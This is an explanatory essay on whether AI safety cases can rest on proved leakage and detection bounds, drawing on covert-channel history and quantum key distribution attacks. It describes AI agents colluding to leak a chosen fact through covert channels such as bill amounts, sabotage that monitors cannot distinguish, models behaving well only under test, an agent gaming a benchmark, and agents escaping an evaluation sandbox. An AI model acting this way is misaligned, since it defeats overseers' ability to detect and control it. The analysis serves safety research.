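# Can AI safety cases rest on worst-case information-theoretic bounds rather than empirical tests?

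## Safety cases, tests and provable limits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and AI developers have begun to adopt them for their most capable models. Most evidence about AI systems comes from tests, including red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. Tests can miss failures that nobody thought to test for, so some researchers propose resting part of the argument on mathematical proof instead.

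Suppose a company runs an AI model on a server that also holds a secret signing key, and must argue that the system will not leak the key or fail catastrophically. It can offer 10,000 tests in which neither happened, or a theorem, for example that no more than 30 bits of information about the key can reach an outsider, whatever the model does. The tests ran on the real server but covered only the inputs the testers chose. The theorem covers every input, but it applies to a mathematical description of the server. Whether the safety case can rest on the theorem depends on how accurately that description matches the real server and on what exactly the theorem limits.

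### The parts of a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Several industries then relied on specific design rules. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened trust in these rules, which gave firms little reason to examine the dangers of their systems as a whole. A safety case requires the developer to examine these dangers and argue that the system is safe, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. Interest in safety cases now extends to AI training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as the ideal form of documentation for frontier training runs. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's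 Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists pre-release safety evidence among the gaps in regulation.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective states what counts as safe enough. In their sample, the risk is unacceptable if an event that kills at least 1,000 people has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports those claims and can include test results, formal proofs, expert judgements and records of the developer's procedures. The scope states the conditions under which the rest holds, such as the version of the model, who can use it and which safeguards are running.

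For the server with the signing key, a very short safety case could read:

- Objective and scope: an outsider who sends up to ten requests to the hosted service has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of then guessing the 128-bit key.
- Argument: the ten replies are all that the outsider receives, each reply has one of 8 fixed forms, and ten such replies carry at most 30 bits about the key.
- Evidence: a proof of the 30-bit limit, a record that the key came from a sound random generator, and test results for the filter that enforces the 8 forms.

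The second line has to be tight enough for the first to follow from it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call a step in an argument deductive if the smaller claims guarantee the larger one, and inductive if they only make it likely. They want steps to be deductive wherever possible, because this forces the writer to state the side conditions, the extra claims without which the step fails. Here the main side condition is that the outsider receives nothing except the ten replies. If a reviewer finds another path out of the server, such as the time each reply takes, that is what they call a defeater. The developer must then show that the path does not matter, or repair the system or the argument.

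If the same case used a record of 10,000 clean tests, it would need an inductive step from "no attempt succeeded" to "probably none will." Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing such evidence by asking how likely it would have been if the claim were false.

### What clean tests and proofs establish

If the server failed at random in 1 of every 1,000 uses, the chance of 10,000 independent tests without a failure would be about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a clean record rises to 37%. At 1 in 100,000 it is 90%, so the record is hardly evidence against that rate, although a service with a million uses a day would fail about ten times daily. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws the same contrast between average-case and worst-case evaluation, noting that excellent average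 performance can hide rare but severe failures.

Passing tests is weaker evidence of safety against an attacker, who does not pick inputs at random. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model left the isolated environment in which OpenAI was evaluating them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, use the breach to illustrate that "no exploit exists" is a statement about every input and every number of steps. One working exploit refutes it, but a finite list of passed tests establishes it only if the list is known to be complete.

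A proof can cover all the inputs without checking each one. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property of the system's state that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation. By induction, no run of any length produces a violation.

Kang and Kim accept only a proof as assurance and regard a system without one as merely lucky so far. A safety case can be less strict, because it only has to show that the system is safe enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 458 prompts without a harmful response are enough to shift the odds tenfold towards a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. Tests may well be enough for common failures. The case for a proof is strongest when failures are rare or when someone is looking for them.

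The theorem about the signing key is a worst-case bound, a proved limit that holds for every behaviour or attacker its assumptions allow. The real server may face something worse than those assumptions allow. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that if a mathematical model has a certain property, and the assumptions connecting the model to the real system hold, then the real system has the property too. Without the second condition, the proof applies only to the model. In 104 papers on software-controlled machines, they counted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and found that the papers rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks explicitly.

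Kang and Kim list four conditions on which any proof of safety depends:

- The program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs.
- The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent.
- The formal definition of safety captures what people mean by safety.
- The description of the system matches the system that the developer deploys.

Mathematicians rely on the first three every day and seldom re-examine them. The fourth is an added burden in security, where an adversary can probe the match on the live system.

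A case from software engineering shows how the last two conditions fail. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent's version ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test, because it regenerated the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, which Krentsel and colleagues call a requirement gap. The test values also did not resemble real ones, which they call a model gap. A machine-checked proof would not have closed either gap. On the server with the signing key, customer records left out of the objective would be a requirement gap, and reply times that reveal information would be a model gap.

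Publishing a proof may even steer attackers towards such gaps. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, a critique of how cryptographers use proofs, repeats the observation that a security theorem helps adversaries by showing them which attacks to avoid. It is therefore safer to design a system around the assumptions of its proof than to look for a proof after building it, and Kang and Kim also recommend this order. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that, in AI safety cases generally, developers tend to call a finished model safe because they could not find anything wrong with it, whereas an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development.

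### Measuring a leak

To say that at most 30 bits can leak, one needs a measure of information. Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

*A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) uses the example of drawing a marble in one of four colours. If the colours are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the outcome is easier to predict and the entropy falls to 1.75 bits. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, when it equals the base-2 logarithm of that number. Eight outcomes therefore have an entropy of at most 3 bits.

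Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is the entropy of the first quantity minus the entropy that remains, on average, once the second is known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

If a secret is a single random bit, a reply that always equals it has 1 bit of mutual information with it. A reply that equals the secret only 75% of the time has about 0.19 bits, and an independent reply has none. Some papers use nats, which are based on natural logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

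Mutual information depends on how likely each value of the secret was beforehand. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all probability distributions of the input. It is also the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) equates a system's worst-case leak with the capacity of the channel from its secret to what an observer sees.

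*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) sets out a two-step proof of the limit for a program with a fixed set of possible outputs. The mutual information between secret and output cannot exceed the entropy of the output, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. One reply with 8 possible forms therefore carries at most 3 bits. Ten such replies have 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ possible sequences, which gives the 30 bits in the safety case above. The proof doesn't depend on what the model computes or intends, so it is especially attractive for systems that nobody fully understands.

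The count must include everything the outsider can observe. If the outsider can also tell a fast reply from a slow one, each reply has 16 distinguishable forms, and the limit rises to 4 bits per reply, or 40 bits for ten. Timing would then be a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody meant it to.

A bound of this kind can also be loose, meaning true but far above the real leak. A password check returns yes or no, so its capacity is 1 bit. For a randomly chosen 64-bit password, *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) puts the average leak of one check at about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, since the answer is almost certainly no. An attacker who already knew that the password was one of two equally likely strings would learn the full bit. A bound that excludes nothing, such as a limit of 128 bits on the leak of a 128-bit key, is vacuous.

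Averages can also hide danger. If a server prints its entire 128-bit key in 1% of runs and reveals nothing in the rest, its mutual information is only 1.28 bits per run, even though an attacker who sees one of those runs learns the whole key. For this reason, *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) considers mutual information unsuitable when an adversary sees only one or a few outputs. It instead uses min-entropy capacity, which measures how much an output can improve the attacker's best guess.

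The number of possible outputs also limits this stricter measure. A reply with 8 possible forms can multiply the chance of guessing correctly in one try by at most 8, and ten such replies can multiply it by at most 2³⁰. For a random 128-bit key, the chance after ten replies is therefore at most 2⁻⁹⁸, far below the objective's limit of one in a billion.

### Measuring detection

Detection requires a different quantity, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. Suppose an honest model uses a certain odd phrase in 10% of its replies, and a model that is secretly sabotaging its task uses it in 30%. If the phrase is the only thing that distinguishes their replies, the distance is 0.2.

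A monitor that sees one reply and raises an alarm whenever the phrase appears has a false-alarm rate of 10% and misses 70% of the sabotaged replies. The two error rates sum to 0.8, which is 1 minus the total variation distance, and no other rule achieves a lower sum. This is because the error rates of a test that raises an alarm on some set of observations sum to 1 minus the difference between the set's probability under the sabotaging model and its probability under the honest model. The total variation distance is the largest such difference. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on catching the mistakes of image and text classifiers, states the equation in this form. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) notes more generally that any test must sometimes err unless the two distributions have essentially no outcomes in common.

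The same scheme applies to the 10,000 tests. A system that never fails always passes them all, while a system that fails once in 100,000 uses passes them all about 90% of the time. The total variation distance between the two distributions of results is roughly 0.095, so for any statistical method applied to the results, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate must sum to at least about 0.905.

### Bounds on the attacker and bounds on the evaluator

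The 30-bit limit and the 0.905 limit are both theorems, but they have different uses in a safety case. The 30-bit limit is a bound on the attacker, a proved limit on what a system or an adversary can do. If its assumptions hold, it can serve as a premise that directly supports the safety claim. The 0.905 limit is a bound on the evaluator, a proved limit on what any tester or monitor can learn from what it sees. It is not evidence that the server is safe or that it is dangerous. It shows when a developer's claim goes beyond what the 10,000 tests can establish and so needs other evidence instead.

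Recent AI research contains many bounds on what an evaluator can learn from tests. Kaur shows that if a type of harm occurs at a rate below about 14 in a million, 100,000 independent tests that find no harm cannot double the odds that the model has half that rate rather than the full rate. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models that misbehave only in a hidden context, and proves a minimum worst-case error for testers who see only inputs and outputs. In its research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for both protocols that work and impossibility results about what monitoring can detect.

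A theorem that two output distributions are nearly indistinguishable can count for or against safety, depending on who has to tell them apart. If an eavesdropper sees nearly the same distribution of messages whichever of two secrets is in use, the small total variation distance protects the secret. But an equally small distance between what a monitor sees from an honest model and from a dishonest one means that sabotage can go unnoticed.

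If an assumption behind a bound on the attacker is false, as with the reply times above, the safety claim loses its support and the real leak may exceed the limit. A false assumption behind a bound on the evaluator can make the tester's position look either worse or better than it is. A tester who can inspect the model's internals may do better than a bound for black-box testing allows, while a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them may leave the tester worse off than calculated under the assumption of independent trials. A safety case can still contain both a proof and test results, given a sound rule for weighing them when either may fail.

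The difference between limiting an attacker and limiting an evaluator matters in all seven cases below. Three come from older security and privacy work, where engineers and attackers have had years to find out how closely each proof fits real equipment and software. The other four come from AI, where researchers now propose similar limits on what a model can leak and what its overseers can detect.

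## Leak limits for classified computers, and why few bits can do great harm

Limits on leaked bits date from the shared computers of the 1970s, which ran different people's programs side by side. Operating systems could already stop one program from opening another's files. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered the harder case of a program that must read confidential data to do its job but must not leak it.

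### A bill that carries secrets

In Lampson's example, a customer runs someone else's program, the service, on private data, and the service's owner receives a copy of the bill. The service can harm the customer by giving wrong results or by secretly passing the data to its owner. Wrong results are themselves evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

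Some leaks are crude, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open, and an operating system can block them. Leaks through the bill are harder to block because the owner has to receive it and the service can hide data in the exact amount. If any charge from $100.00 to $110.23 would look plausible, the service can choose among 1,024 amounts, so one bill can carry 10 bits. If the service may charge only whole dollars, 11 amounts remain and the bill carries at most about 3.5 bits. Lampson expected that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take stronger measures.

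Even permission to read a file can be enough to leak data. On systems that do not let one program write to a file while another is reading it, a service can signal a 1 by holding a file open and a 0 by closing it, and the owner's program receives the bit by trying to write. A service can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which slows other programs in a pattern that the owner can detect. Other activity on the machine makes this signal noisy, but a suitable code gets the data through as long as the effect is not zero. Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for paths like the slowdown, which nobody intended for communication, and classed the bill as a legitimate channel. The bill is also a covert channel in the wider sense of a path that carries information it was not meant to carry.

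Forbidding the service to call any other program would stop these leaks, but few useful programs could run under that rule. Lampson's alternative, masking, lets the customer determine everything that enters the channel. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service's owner can only accept or reject it. The operating system makes the service's use of the machine follow a pattern the customer specified, slowing the service down or adding pointless disk accesses if necessary.

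Because this can be expensive, Lampson mentioned bounding the capacity of the covert channels as a cheaper option for customers who can tolerate some leakage. The 30-bit limit on the signing key is such a bound. Bounds of this kind cover only the channels that the analyst has listed, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

### Thresholds in bits per second

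The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of December 1985, nicknamed the Orange Book, was an official standard for grading computers that would hold information at several levels of classification. For the higher grades, developers had to search for covert channels and determine the maximum rate at which each could leak information. Covert channels include storage channels, in which one program alters something that another can read, and timing channels, in which a program signals by changing how long the system takes to respond.

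The Orange Book's section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* contains three thresholds:

- A rate above 100 bits per second counts as high. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and the department thought it wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output.
- A maximum rate below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. Slow channels are often deeply embedded in a system's design, and closing them could make the system much slower for legitimate users.
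- If a channel can exceed 1 bit every 10 seconds, the system should where possible be able to record its use, so that administrators can detect and correct significant leaks.

These reasons concern the speed of equipment and the cost of repairs. None depends on how many bits an adversary needs to do damage, which varies greatly from secret to secret. The table shows how long three secrets would take to leak at each rate.

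| Leak rate | A yes-or-no fact | A 128-bit key | A 1-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 0.01 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 bit per second | 1 second | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 93 days |
| 1 bit per 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 21 minutes | 2.5 years |

At 1 bit per second, the limit of what the department found acceptable, a 128-bit key leaks in about two minutes. Rate limits protect large files much better, which is why researchers have proposed similar limits for the enormous files that hold an AI model's weights.

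Developers could measure the rates or make an engineering estimate rather than derive them from a proof, and only the highest grade required formal methods in the analysis. A measured rate is a test result that reflects the fastest signalling method the testers found, and an attacker may find a faster one.

Two years later, Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) defined the leak rate precisely. Earlier models could show whether information flowed from one user to another, but not how much. Millen treated the whole computer as a channel, as defined in Claude Shannon's information theory. The input is everything the sending user does between two readings by the receiving user, the output is what the receiver reads, and everyone else's activity is noise. The leak rate is the capacity of this channel, because a malicious program could adopt whichever behaviour sends the most information through.

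Millen's example is a machine with a single switch, which is in position 0 or 1. Every user can flip it, and the receiver can look at it. If nobody else touches the switch, the sender can transmit 1 bit per reading by flipping it or leaving it alone. If the other users' flips are as likely to be odd in number as even, and the receiver does not know which, the receiver learns nothing. In general, if the others make an even number of flips with probability q, the capacity in bits per reading is

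C = 1 − q log₂(1/q) − (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)).

For q = 0.9 this is about 0.53 bits. With one reading per second, the same machine could leak 1 bit per second, the Orange Book's threshold, or nothing at all, depending on how users with no part in the leak behave. A worst-case bound has to allow for an attacker who knows or controls those users' flips, so it must be the full 1 bit per reading. To use a lower figure, a safety case must include an assumption about the other users' behavior. Millen found such calculations tedious even for a small machine. He later contributed to the bandwidth estimation material in the US government's guide to covert channel analysis, written mainly by Gligor (1993).

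### Messages too short for a rate to catch

Capacity is a long-run rate, so it can miss a short leak. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) described a channel that has zero capacity and still leaks. The first bit takes 1 clock tick to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as the message grows. Yet 4 bits get through without error in 15 ticks. A channel that transmits 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

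With ticks of one second, the channel with doubling delays would need about 10³¹ years to transmit a 128-bit key but only one second to transmit a yes-or-no fact. An analyst who looked only at the channel's capacity would not see this difference.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion", which specifies how long a leaked message may be, how quickly it may leak and how accurately. For instance, a rule might forbid any 10-bit message from getting through within a week with better than 60% accuracy. Designers could tighten the rule for more sensitive data. The criterion is closer than capacity to what a safety case needs, because it limits total leakage over a stated period.

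They also argued that practical secure systems will never be entirely free of covert channels, because closing them conflicts with reliability and speed. A program that sends an update to a more highly classified program needs confirmation that the update arrived. The receiving program can leak data by delaying its acknowledgements. Removing the acknowledgements closes the channel, but the sender may then lose data without detecting the loss.

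Another of their examples is a database in which an update takes effect only if every user with a copy votes for it. A user with access to secrets can signal to a user without access by voting for or against. Random votes against updates would add noise to the signal, but they would also block honest updates. If each of 15 users votes against at random 10% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15 bits, and an honest user needs almost five attempts on average to complete an update.

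### A sender that chooses what to leak

If some capacity always remains, the harm depends on how the sender uses it. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, revisits Lampson's billing program with AI agents in place of ordinary software. Here the customer can neither compute the bill nor check it exactly, because the billing code is proprietary and too complicated. The only guarantee left is that the leak cannot exceed the capacity of one bill multiplied by the number of bills. Schroeder de Witt accepts this bound but disputes that a small leak implies small harm.

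Suppose the customer's data contain thousands of details, including whether a certain person has a serious illness. A program that leaked one bit regardless of its content would probably reveal something useless. An AI agent can work out which detail would do the most damage and send only that one. The receiving agent has to know which question the bit answers, but the two agents don't need the channel to agree on it. If both can identify the most damaging fact about a person, they can choose the same question separately. That fact is a Schelling point, game theorists' term for an option people choose without communicating because they expect each other to choose it. The service then only has to make the bill an odd number of cents for yes and an even number for no.

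According to Schroeder de Witt, a leakage bound supports a conclusion about harm only if the security argument also establishes at least one of three facts:

- The sender is not strategic, meaning that it does not select information for the harm it would do.
- The sender and the receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

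Ordinary reductions in capacity often satisfy the entropy condition when the harm is spread over many bits, as in a long document. The condition is much harder to satisfy when the harm depends on a single fact, such as a diagnosis or whether someone is likely to default on a loan.

The paper's argument is conceptual, with no new theorem or experiment. To support the assumption that AI agents can coordinate in this way, it cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games. It describes the evidence that agents can build secure covert channels as preliminary. Even so, a developer would find it hard to establish either of the first two conditions. Nobody can fully specify how a trained model behaves, so for now nobody can prove that it is not strategic. Two models trained on much the same text probably also share a lot of knowledge.

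Schroeder de Witt considers the objection that more capable AI would help overseers as much as agents, and replies that overseers would mostly use it to improve monitoring and reduce channel capacity, while agents would get better at building hidden channels and choosing what to send. Better monitoring could still help if it caught the leak before anyone acted on it, but a one-bit message leaves little time for that.

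The contrast with ordinary software is less sharp than the paper suggests. Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program, and the owner of a service may have written that program to send the most damaging fact. Millen's analysis likewise allows for a malicious program that picks the most effective way of signalling. The sender in a worst-case analysis was therefore always strategic. An AI agent, however, can select what to leak without a malicious programmer, on the spot, and from data that nobody had examined beforehand.

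The condition on entropy is also too weak. A capacity below the entropy of a fact prevents the sender from transmitting it with certainty, but a hint may be enough to cause harm. A reply that matches a random yes-or-no fact 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits about it, well below the fact's entropy of 1 bit, yet it raises the adversary's chance of a correct guess from 50% to 75%. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt sets the stricter condition that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

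### From leaked bits to expected harm

Researchers in quantitative information flow, the field that measures leaks from programs, had already studied the gap between leaked bits and harm. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) argued that the number of bits a theory assigns to a leak should be useful for calculating a bound on the resulting threat. Mutual information fails this test when the adversary gets one guess at the secret. For the server that prints its whole key in 1% of runs, mutual information is only 1.28 bits per run, whereas the min-entropy capacity is about 121 bits.

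An adversary may want something other than the whole secret. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, therefore use a gain function g(w, x), the value to the adversary of taking action w when the secret is x. The action might be a guess at the whole secret or at one part of it, or a decision that depends on it, such as whether to buy a company's shares. If the secret is x with probability π(x), the adversary's best expected gain before the leak is

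V = max over w of Σ π(x) g(w, x),

where the sum runs over all values of x. After the leak, the adversary can choose a different action for each output. Let V′ be the best expected gain in that case, averaged over the outputs. If the channel has at most 2ᵏ possible outputs, and no gain is negative, then

V′ ≤ 2ᵏ V.

The proof is short. An adversary who cannot see the channel can pick one of the 2ᵏ outputs at random and act as if it had arrived. With probability 1/2ᵏ the pick matches the real output, and the adversary then does as well as someone who saw it. Otherwise the gain is at least zero. The expected gain of this strategy is therefore at least V′/2ᵏ. Since V is the best expected gain possible without a leak, V is also at least V′/2ᵏ.

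The proof makes no assumption about how the sender encodes the data or what the adversary wants. It holds even if the sender is strategic and shares any amount of background knowledge with the adversary, provided that the adversary's gain before the leak is calculated with that knowledge included. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach*, built the same generality into a measure called maximal leakage. It is the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the chance of correctly guessing any function of the secret, so it covers the most damaging fact without the analyst having to identify it. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2024), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, extended this measure to a wider class of gains from guessing.

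Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that this field already distinguishes leakage from harm and studies strategic adversaries, but argues that the analyst in such models specifies in advance what the adversary values, whereas strategic agents can choose the most harmful fact. This argument is weak against a bound that holds for every non-negative gain function at once. Such a bound still connects leakage to harm when the sender is strategic, even if none of the three conditions holds. However, it limits only the factor by which the expected gain can grow. To limit the gain itself, one must also know what the adversary could achieve before the leak.

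If an adversary has a 50% chance of guessing a yes-or-no fact, one leaked bit can double that chance to 100%, so the bound is true but rules nothing out.

If an adversary has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a secret, a leak of 20 bits can multiply that chance by at most 2²⁰, or about a million, to roughly 1 in 950. That might be tolerable for a secret of minor value, but the objective for the signing key requires a chance below one in a billion.

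If 1 bit leaks about a random 128-bit key, the adversary's chance of guessing the key in one try rises from 2⁻¹²⁸ to at most 2⁻¹²⁷, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, so the key is practically as safe as before. Schroeder de Witt's warning is therefore right about yes-or-no facts, which the adversary already has a good chance of guessing and a single bit can settle, but it does not apply to a well-chosen key.

The factor by which a leak multiplies an adversary's chance of success can be misleading on its own. Alvim and colleagues consider 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords and a program that reveals the password of one user, chosen at random. For an adversary who needs all 1,000 passwords, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. For an adversary who needs any one password, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. The leak multiplies the chance by 2¹⁰ in both cases.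 They suggest, as a rough guide, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference between the two chances are large. A safety case should report the chance after the leak, because its objective limits that chance.

The same program shows that counting outputs can give a loose bound. It has 1,024,000 possible outputs, one for each combination of user and password, so counting them allows a factor of about 2²⁰. The exact maximum is the sum, over all outputs, of the highest probability that any secret gives to each output. Here that probability is 1/1,000 for every output, so the sum is 1,024, or 2¹⁰. Counting is still attractive when nobody can calculate these probabilities, as with a large AI model.

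The requirement that no gain be negative matters in practice because many adversaries lose something when they are wrong, and a small leak can make an attack worthwhile that uncertainty had deterred. Suppose a blackmailer gains 1 from a correct accusation and loses 19 from a false one, so that accusing pays only with more than 95% confidence. If the accusation is equally likely to be true or false, the blackmailer does nothing and gains 0. If one leaked bit reveals which it is, the blackmailer accuses only when the accusation is true, which happens half the time. The expected gain rises from 0 to 0.5, an increase that no multiplicative factor can bound.

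An analyst can avoid this problem by measuring damage to the victim, counting no damage as zero. The starting value is then the greatest expected damage an attacker could do by acting blindly, even if no sensible attacker would act that way. The bound applies again, but it may be much looser than a forecast of how attackers really behave.

### Choosing a limit that fits the secret

A claim about harm is best based on the total number of outputs the adversary can distinguish while the secret still matters, together with an estimate of what the adversary could do without them. Both are available for the signing key. An outsider starts with a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of guessing it, and a leak of up to 98 bits still leaves that chance below the objective of one in a billion. At 3 bits per reply, the bound meets the objective for up to 32 replies and becomes vacuous at 43. The safety case therefore depends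 on its limit of ten requests, which the developer has to enforce even against an outsider who opens several accounts.

A capacity in bits per second supports the same claim only if it sets a limit on the total leak. A channel that leaks 1 bit per second reaches 98 bits in 98 seconds. Replacing the key every minute would keep the chance of guessing any one key below one in a billion, if the old key is then worthless and no more than 60 bits can leak in any minute. A long-run average of 1 bit per second does not guarantee that 60-bit limit, because the channel may leak faster in short bursts, as Moskowitz and Kang described. Shannon capacity is better suited to harm that grows with the volume of data, such as copying a large archive over several months.

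Even a one-bit limit cannot protect a yes-or-no fact that an adversary can already guess half the time. If the server also held customer records, the 30-bit limit that protects the signing key would let an outsider learn the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about the customers. The developer would then have to close the channel completely, keep the records off the server, or follow Schroeder de Witt's recommendation and design the system to limit the harm even if the facts leak.

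## Quantum key distribution: a proof of secrecy and the devices that broke it

Engineers estimated or measured how fast a covert channel could leak. In quantum key distribution (QKD), two parties agree on a secret key by exchanging single particles of light, and a theorem limits what even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can know about the key. Some vendors have advertised security "guaranteed" by the laws of physics, and government agencies have had to decide how much to rely on the theorem when judging real equipment.

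### Building a key from single photons

Cryptographers call the two parties Alice and Bob and the eavesdropper Eve. In the best-known protocol, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed in 1984, each photon carries one bit in its polarisation, the direction in which the light oscillates. Alice encodes each bit in one of two ways, called bases. In one basis, vertical means 0 and horizontal means 1; in the other, the two diagonals mean 0 and 1. Measuring a photon in the basis Alice used gives her bit, but measuring it in the other basis gives a random bit and destroys the original.

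1. Alice chooses a random bit and a random basis for each photon, and sends it.
2. Bob measures each photon in a basis that he chooses at random.
3. Over an ordinary public line, they announce their bases but not their bits, and keep only the photons for which the bases match.
4. They reveal a random sample of the remaining bits and count the disagreements. If there are too many, they stop.
5. They correct the errors in the rest, then compress the result into a shorter key about which Eve knows almost nothing.

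Quantum mechanics prevents Eve from copying a photon in an unknown state. She can measure the photon and send Bob a replacement, but she picks the wrong basis half the time. Bob's result is then random and disagrees with Alice's bit half the time. If Eve does this to every photon, a quarter of the compared bits will be wrong on average, and the chance that 100 compared bits all agree is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

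She could also measure only some of the photons, which causes fewer errors but teaches her less. Real fibres cause errors too, so the proof blames Eve for all of them. In the version that Peter Shor and John Preskill published in 2000, the share of matching-basis bits that survives as secret key in a long run is

r = 1 − 2h(Q), where h(Q) = Q log₂(1/Q) + (1 − Q) log₂(1/(1 − Q))

and Q is the error rate. One h(Q) makes up for the information that Alice and Bob reveal while correcting errors, and the other for the most that Eve could have learned from the photons. At an error rate of 5%, about 43% of the bits survive. At 11%, none do.

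The result is a bound on the attacker, Eve, which Alice and Bob calculate afresh in each session from an error rate they have just measured. By contrast, a developer can calculate the 30-bit limit on the signing key before switching on the server.

The full guarantee includes a small probability of failure, since Eve might get lucky in step 4. If that probability is at most 10⁻¹⁰, her chance of guessing a 128-bit key that Alice and Bob later use is at most 10⁻¹⁰ plus the 2⁻¹²⁸ chance that a blind guess is right. *The debate over QKD* (Renner and Wolf, 2023) stresses that faster computers and new algorithms cannot change this bound. Ordinary public-key cryptography has no comparable guarantee, because it relies on mathematical problems that nobody has yet found a quick way to solve.

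### What the proof assumes

For the 1984 protocol, the proof's main assumptions are:

- The source emits one photon at a time, in exactly the state that Alice chose. Real lasers sometimes emit two, and Eve could keep the spare. Later protocols allow for this.
- The detectors respond to single photons, equally well for both bit values and both bases, and Eve cannot control when they respond.
- Eve cannot predict the random choices of bits and bases.
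- Nothing else that reveals those choices leaves either laboratory.
- Eve can listen to the public line but cannot impersonate anyone on it. Alice and Bob need a shared secret or a trusted third party to ensure this.

The assumption about detectors failed most severely. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, took control of the detectors in two commercial systems, Clavis2 from ID Quantique and QPN 5505 from MagiQ Technologies. Steady bright light blinded the detectors to single photons, so they responded only to pulses above a certain brightness.

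Eve can then measure Alice's photons herself and send each result to Bob as a bright pulse. If Bob chose the same basis as Eve, the whole pulse reaches one detector, which registers Eve's bit. If he chose the other basis, the pulse splits between two detectors and is too weak to trigger either. Bob therefore records only bits that Eve already has. He misses half the pulses, but a long fibre loses more photons than that. Eve listens to the public discussion, repeats Bob's processing and ends up with the same key.

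Lydersen and colleagues did not build a complete eavesdropping device for the two products. Such a device had already worked on a 290-metre experimental link, and they thought their effort would be better spent on fixing the vulnerability. ID Quantique introduced countermeasures, while MagiQ said it had discontinued its model.

The theorem remained true, unlike some privacy proofs that software audits later refuted. It guarantees secrecy if the detectors behave as described, and these did not. The error count in step 4 gave no warning because Bob measured it with the detectors that Eve controlled. A safety case that cited both the theorem and months of normal error rates would have seemed to rest on two pieces of evidence, but both depended on the same false assumption that the detectors behaved as described.

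A light meter at the entrance to Bob's equipment, which seemed an adequate defence against blinding, might miss some faint control pulses, and the security proof would have to account for its readings. Lydersen and colleagues did not know how to design a detector that nobody could hack, but they regarded the attack as a sign of QKD's maturity, since older cryptography had also improved through public attacks. That comparison is fair, but it implies that confidence in the equipment comes from experts trying and failing to break it, which is ordinary test evidence.

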